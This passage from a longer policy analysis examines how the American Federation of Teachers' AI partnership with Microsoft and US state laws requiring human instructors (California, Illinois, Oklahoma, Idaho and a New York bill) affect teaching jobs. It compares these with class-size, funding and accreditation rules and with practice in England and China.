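The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) bargains over AI products and also works with the companies that make them. In July 2025 it announced the National Academy for AI Instruction, which offers free AI training to the union's 1.8 million members. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are funding the academy with $23 million over five years. The AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, told Education Week (2025) that "human beings, not the machine, are in charge of education".

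On September 9, 2026, the academy and Microsoft signed a 30-page agreement on AI in schools. *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) lists its main terms. Microsoft may not use student or teacher data to train AI models, except for specific safety purposes. It must report data breaches within 72 hours, and the agreement bans AI "companions" for students. School districts can add these terms to their own contracts with Microsoft, which makes them legally enforceable.

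Neither the academy nor the agreement protects jobs. The academy trains teachers, but that training doesn't oblige districts to keep them. The AFT's announcement lists the agreement's three priorities as privacy, safety and transparency, and doesn't mention staffing. It does promise human oversight of decisions by AI, but one person could oversee decisions about a thousand students. Microsoft would have been an odd partner for a promise about jobs anyway, because districts decide how many teachers to employ.

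Under one term, districts will get notice of new AI features and control over whether to use them, which could still help unions indirectly. Someone in the district would have to decide to switch on automated marking, and the local union could then demand to negotiate. That would address part of the European problem.

Josh Golin, of the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told Common Dreams that the agreement places "an unfair burden on schools" and does too little to keep children safe, because legislators have failed to set rules for the whole industry. The World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) objects that Microsoft signed the agreement with an organisation it mostly funds, since it provides $12.5 million of the academy's $23 million. The article adds that the agreement expires after two years, leaves out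 general products such as Microsoft 365 and Copilot, and never went to a vote of the union's members.

The World Socialist Web Site is hostile to union leaders in general, but the conflict of interest is real. A union that depends on a company's money has a reason to go easy on it, even if nobody asks it to. Weingarten says the union approached the companies: "We went to them, they didn't come to us." This doesn't show whether the money has influenced the union since.

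The AFT's conduct is better evidence, and most of it counts against the charge. In May 2026 Weingarten called for a ban on AI that primary pupils use directly, under which the academy's funders would lose customers. The union also gave St. Paul's teachers much of the contract language they used to seek job protection. Weil, who is also the academy's chief executive, sent it to them. The $23 million over five years is only about $2.50 per member a year, so the union could probably survive without it, but the academy, which signed the agreement, could not. The AFT is now negotiating over the same standards with OpenAI and Anthropic, the other two funders.

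## Laws that require a human teacher

A state law can cover every public college or school in a state, whether or not the staff have a union, while a union contract covers only the employer that signs it and expires after a few years. Since 2024 California has passed four laws, and Illinois one, that require a human in certain teaching jobs. Oklahoma and Idaho have put related rules into broader laws on AI in schools. Most of these laws rule out courses without a human teacher, but none sets how many teachers a school or college must employ.

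### California's community colleges

California's first law, AB 2370, covers community colleges, which mainly offer two-year degrees and vocational courses. The state already required their instructors to have qualifications, usually a master's degree in the subject or, for vocational courses, a lower degree plus work experience. *AB 2370* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Higher Education's analysis of the bill, pointed out that these rules never specified that an instructor had to be a person.

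The law took effect on January 1, 2025. Its key words are "The instructor of record for a course of instruction shall be a person", who must meet the state's minimum qualifications or have equivalent ones. Government Technology's *CA to Bar Community Colleges from Replacing Profs With AI* noted that the law doesn't mention AI grading or tutoring.

Legislators had considered much stronger wording. The April 2024 text of the bill, LegiScan's *CA AB2370* (2024), shows a deleted sentence saying that AI "shall not be used to replace faculty" in teaching students or interacting with them regularly. Colleges could have used AI only as a "peripheral tool". That version might have protected the nine lecturers who lost their sections in the earlier example of an AI-assisted course, while the final version protects only the one who stayed as instructor of record.

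SB 241 extended the rule to librarians, counsellors, administrators and several other jobs from January 1, 2026. According to the California Assembly Committee on Higher Education's analysis, *SB 241* (2025), the only qualification in state law for a few of these jobs was a certificate that no longer exists, so for those jobs the new law requires little more than that a human do the work. The same analysis is wrong to describe AB 2370 as a response to the Boston University message about using AI during a strike, because the bill was introduced in February 2024, a month before that strike.

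The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 241* (2025) includes a clause that lets staff use AI tools "in providing services to community college students". A college could cite this clause to defend an AI tutor, since tutoring is a service to students.

### California State University and public schools

SB 928, which the governor signed on August 27, 2026, applies nearly the same rule to California State University. It should take effect on January 1, 2027, the usual date for California laws. It covers professors, lecturers, librarians, counsellors and coaches, including part-time and temporary staff, and has the same exception for AI tools. The university's trustees set the qualifications.

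The law would probably not settle a dispute like the one over the alleged counselling bot in Sacramento. A bot can't hold a counsellor's job, but a campus hasn't appointed a bot to that job by linking to it for times when no counsellor is free.

AB 2148 covers public schools, including charter schools. The governor signed it on June 30, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to EdSource. According to GovBuddy's *AB 2148* (2026), the law is short and defines both a public school employee and "a contractor performing services in a public school" as "a natural person", the legal term for a human being as opposed to a company.

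The version of AB 2148 that legislators discussed in April would have let teachers refuse to use any educational software without being punished, and would have barred employers from disciplining them on the basis of AI output. The California Assembly Committee on Education's *AB 2148* (2026) reports that an association of small school districts objected that basic school functions depend on software for attendance and grades. Legislators removed both protections. The California Senate Committee on Education's *AB 2148* (2026) describes the remainder as "primarily" a statement of the legislature's intent.

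AB 2148 defines an employee but doesn't require every class to have one. Software that a school licenses isn't an employee, so the definition doesn't obviously affect it. The part about contractors is odd, because schools hire bus companies and builders, and a company isn't a natural person. Courts probably wouldn't conclude that schools may hire only self-employed individuals, but it is unclear whether a school could hire a company whose tutors are all software.

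### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0201* (HB 1859) requires the faculty member who teaches a community college course to be a qualified individual. It also bars courses from using AI "as the sole source of instruction" in place of a faculty member, though faculty can still use AI to add to their teaching. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on August 15, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

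Illinois's law is stricter than California's in one respect, because it refers to the person who "teaches" the course, while California's instructor of record could be responsible for the grades without giving a lesson. But the word "sole" lets colleges argue that a few live lectures a term are enough. The original bill didn't contain that word. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB1859* (2025), the original version would have barred a course from using AI in place of its primary instructor, but a Senate amendment replaced it.

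### New York, Oklahoma and Idaho

New York's proposal is broader than any of these laws. The New York State Assembly's *Human-Led Instruction and Artificial Intelligence in Schools* (2026), bill A11662, would prohibit public and private schools from using AI, a chatbot or an avatar as the "primary instructor". They could use AI only as a supplement, under the direct supervision of a certified educator. The Assembly sent the bill to its Education Committee on July 31, 2026. If it doesn't pass before the two-year session ends in December, its sponsor will have to reintroduce it.

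A separate New York State Senate bill, *Humanoid robots and artificial intelligence avatars in instructional settings* (2026), would bar only robots with a physical body from teaching. Despite the bill's title, an avatar on a screen could still teach.

The Oklahoma Legislature's *Oklahoma Responsible Technology in Schools Act* (2026) took effect on July 1, 2026, and requires school staff to direct all AI use in public schools. An educator or another authorised employee must also review AI output "prior to use in instruction, feedback, assessment, or decision-making". Taken literally, this requirement would mean that someone had to check every reply from an AI tutor before the pupil saw it. Human tutors did this in the British mathematics trial, but Khanmigo, which Khan Academy offers to Oklahoma districts, answers pupils directly. Legislators probably didn't mean to ban such tools, because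 the law sets separate conditions for AI that gives pupils feedback. The State Board of Education can issue rules to clarify this.

Oklahoma parents can also withdraw a child from AI tools at any time, and the school must still give that child the core lessons. A school therefore can't rely on AI alone, though it might meet this requirement with a textbook or a recorded lesson.

Idaho's law has the strongest wording. The Idaho Legislature's *Generative artificial intelligence in education framework* (2026) requires the state education department to write a framework ensuring that no generative AI "replaces or eliminates a human teacher". MultiState (2026), a firm that tracks state legislation, summarises this as a ban on replacing teachers, but the law's effect depends on what the department writes. The department planned to bring a draft policy to the State Board of Education in August,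 according to Idaho Education News' *‘Constant battle’*.

### Four ways to teach with fewer people

The differences are easier to see when the laws are applied to particular cases. Suppose a school or college wants to:

- run a course with no human teacher
- put 500 students in one course with AI tutors and a single instructor of record
- have software teach while an unlicensed guide supervises
- use an avatar of a real lecturer to deliver the lessons

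| Law | No human | One instructor, 500 students | Unlicensed guide | Avatar of a lecturer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California community colleges and State University | Forbids | Allows | Allows if a qualified person is instructor of record | Allows if a qualified person is instructor of record |
| California public schools, AB 2148 | Unclear | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Illinois community colleges | Forbids | Allows if the instructor does some teaching | Forbids unless a qualified person also teaches | Allows if a qualified person also teaches |
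| Oklahoma public schools | Forbids | Unclear | Unclear | Allows if staff review the content first |
| New York schools, A11662 (proposed) | Forbids | Unclear | Forbids | Forbids as primary instructor |

The table covers each law on its own, and other rules may still prevent what it allows.

An instructor of record with 500 students could have almost no contact with them. Spending ten minutes with each student over the term would take her 83 hours, nearly half of the 180 hours that each lecturer spent on a course in the earlier example. California's laws don't require even those ten minutes. It is hard to see how one teacher could directly supervise 500 pupils under New York's bill, but the bill doesn't define direct supervision.

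A guide is a natural person, so a public school that used one would comply with AB 2148. CFT (2026), a California teachers' union that co-sponsored the bill, had cited two private Alpha schools in the state as a reason to act urgently. The law doesn't cover private schools, so both can continue to operate as before.

New York's bill would cover Alpha's campus in New York City, where software probably counts as the primary instructor in the core subjects. It could also restrict much more traditional private schools. New York doesn't require private-school teachers to be state-certified, so under the bill, a school without certified teachers couldn't use AI even as a supplement.

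None of the enacted laws mentions avatars. If a lecturer leaves a Californian college and her avatar keeps teaching, the college must name another qualified person as instructor of record, but the human-teacher law doesn't stop it from using her face. To prevent that, she would have to rely on her contract or on laws about likeness. In Illinois, a college could also argue that when an avatar reads a lecturer's own script, the instruction comes from the lecturer and not from AI. It would still need a qualified individual who teaches the course.

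### What fixes the number of posts

A human-teacher rule requires only one person per course, but a class-size limit makes the minimum depend on enrolment:

minimum number of classes = students ÷ maximum class size, rounded up

With a limit of 25 students per class, a course for 500 students needs 20 classes. But the limit doesn't guarantee any lecturer a set number of hours. A college could give the 20 classes to four full-time lecturers with five each, or to 20 part-time lecturers with one each.

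A 2022 New York State law limits New York City's classes to between 20 and 25 pupils, depending on the grade. A year later, the city's Independent Budget Office estimated that schools would need about 17,700 more teachers to comply. By contrast, California's legislature didn't send any of its four human-teacher laws to a fiscal committee for a cost review. It would very likely have done so if a law had required colleges to keep thousands of lecturers.

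Class-size limits can harm pupils as well as strain budgets. When California paid schools to shrink classes in the early grades in 1996, many schools had to hire teachers without full credentials. Limits also fail to protect teaching jobs if they exempt teaching by software, as Florida's did when Miami-Dade moved students into online labs.

Licensing rules determine who can do the work, so they stop schools from saving money by hiring cheaper adults. They are much stronger when combined with a class-size limit. The school of 600 pupils could still have saved money under either rule alone, but not under both.

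### Funding and accreditation

Funding rules may protect teaching posts more than the new laws do, because an employer that breaks the funding rules loses money. Under section 46300 of California's Education Code, a district generally gets state money for a pupil's attendance only while a district employee with a teaching credential directly supervises the pupil. This rule, not AB 2148, makes Alpha's model hard to copy in an ordinary Californian public school. AB 2148 removes any doubt that the employee must be human. Independent study has different attendance rules, but they limit the number of pupils per credentialed teacher.

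California's community colleges must spend at least half of their core educational budget on classroom instructors' pay. A college that replaced many lecturers with software could break this rule. The rule applies to total pay, however, so the college could still comply by employing fewer lecturers at higher salaries.

US colleges depend on federal student aid, which comes with conditions. An online course must include "regular and substantive interaction" between students and instructors who meet the standards of the college's accreditor, the organisation that vouches for the college's quality. Otherwise the government treats the course as a correspondence course, and a college that teaches more than half of its courses this way loses access to the aid. Most colleges therefore already had a strong reason to keep a human instructor in each online course, though the rule doesn't limit how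 many students can share that instructor.

### England and China

England relies on general staffing rules instead of a law about AI teachers. Infant classes, for children aged about five to seven, may have no more than 30 pupils per school teacher, with some exceptions, but there is no such limit for older pupils. Sixty infant pupils therefore need two teachers, however good the software is, and teaching assistants don't count.

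England's rules on qualifications are looser. Schools run by local authorities generally need qualified teachers, though support staff can teach under a qualified teacher's direction. Academies, which get public money but are independent of local authorities, have had more freedom over qualifications since 2012. This helps explain why the trust that ran the Bacup school could plan to put apprentices in some classrooms. The government introduced a bill in December 2024 to reduce academies' freedom.

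China has addressed AI more directly, but in guidance rather than law. In 2025 its Ministry of Education told schoolteachers not to let generative AI take over their teaching role, and told schools not to let primary pupils use open-ended chatbots on their own. Since 2014, staffing standards have allowed schools one post, teaching or non-teaching, for every 19 primary pupils, 13.5 lower-secondary pupils or 12.5 upper-secondary pupils.

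The English and Chinese ratios, like class-size limits in a union contract, apply whatever the reason for a job cut. They do not protect teachers' jobs when the number of children falls, or cover university lecturers.

### The limits in New York City and Los Angeles

In September 2026 the two largest US school districts restricted students' use of AI. Education Week reported that New York City's ban on generative AI covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026) describes a New York State bill, A9190, that would similarly limit most classroom use below ninth grade.

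These limits protect some teaching work for now, because a school can't hand lessons to a chatbot that pupils may not use. But limits on students' use don't stop a district from marking with AI, enlarging its classes or leaving posts empty. The district could also lift the limits without negotiating over jobs. AB 2148, by contrast, requires school employees to be human but lets every pupil use a chatbot. Los Angeles will be subject to both AB 2148 and its district's moratorium from January, unless the district ends the moratorium first.

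### Arguments for the laws

Supporters argue that students learn better from people. In AAUP's *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Troy Swanson, a librarian at an Illinois community college, points out that instructors are often the first to notice when a student stops attending or seems withdrawn. CFT goes further and says that AI "does now and always will fall far short" of a trained teacher. Nobody can know that about future AI, and AI has already matched people at some teaching tasks in short trials. The laws are easier to defend on the grounds that nobody has shown that students taught by AI alone finish whole courses and remember as much as students taught by people. That would justify a rule for now, but neither California's laws nor Illinois's includes a date for reviewing the evidence.

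Accountability is a better argument for a permanent rule, because it doesn't depend on AI teaching badly. Grades affect whether students keep financial aid, transfer to a university or get a professional licence. Swanson argues that people trust college credits because qualified faculty award them. A student who gets an unfair grade also needs someone who can change it. A human instructor of record can meet both needs, but only if she has time to read the work, which is doubtful with 500 students.

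The laws are also preventive, which has made them easy to pass in California. A college that has already merged sections and spent the savings would need new money to undo the change, so it would fight a ban much harder than a college that has changed nothing. The Assembly Committee on Higher Education recorded no opposition to SB 928, and the Senate's education committee recorded none to the final AB 2148, although two education bodies had opposed its broader version.

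The lack of opposition may also mean that the laws cost employers very little. Under the Illinois law, a college facing budget pressure could still merge ten sections into one, as long as a qualified person taught it. The law's text therefore doesn't support the claim by Swanson, whose union initiated it, that it prevents colleges from using budget pressure as a pretext to "hollow out" their faculty.

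### Arguments against them

Paul Jacobs, a Republican legislator who opposed the Illinois law, calls it too vague to enforce. The law uses the definition of AI in the Illinois Human Rights Act, although Jacobs complains in The Center Square's *Banning AI instruction in college could stifle innovation, IL lawmaker says* that it "doesn't really define AI". But he is right about enforcement, because the law sets no penalty and assigns nobody to check that colleges comply. It also doesn't specify how much teaching a person must do before AI stops being the only source of instruction. A minimum number of live teaching hours would be clearer and protect more work. South Carolina's proposed H.B. 5253 would address enforcement by letting parents go to court if a school let AI replace a licensed teacher in core lessons or grading, according to FutureEd.

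Jacobs also says AI could easily teach some classes, and fears that the law will block useful experiments. He has a point about experiments, since the evidence lacks a comparison of a teacher with AI alone over a whole course, and an Illinois community college can't offer the AI-taught version as an ordinary course.

A law could make an exception for trials that have volunteers, an end date and independent evaluation. Utah's proposed S.B. 322 would let schools test educational technology for five years, with statewide expansion only after an evaluation and a vote by legislators. But it would also require a human to oversee the AI, so schools couldn't test AI teaching on its own.

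The staff who analysed AB 2370 asked whether colleges and unions should negotiate the role of AI locally instead. Local contracts can fit a particular campus better than a state law, and they can protect hours and class sizes. But they can't help teachers in states that prohibit collective bargaining, and a part-time lecturer whose union has little power may get more protection from even a weak law than from any contract the union could negotiate.

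The hardest cases are courses for which no qualified teacher applies. A strict law could leave students in a remote town with no physics course, even if software could teach them some physics. California's college laws are more flexible, because the instructor of record can work remotely and a college can accept qualifications equivalent to the state minimum. If a college still finds nobody, a temporary exemption seems better than cancelling the course. The college should have to show that it advertised the job at its normal pay, and to advertise it again every year. Otherwise, it could use the exemption to stop hiring.
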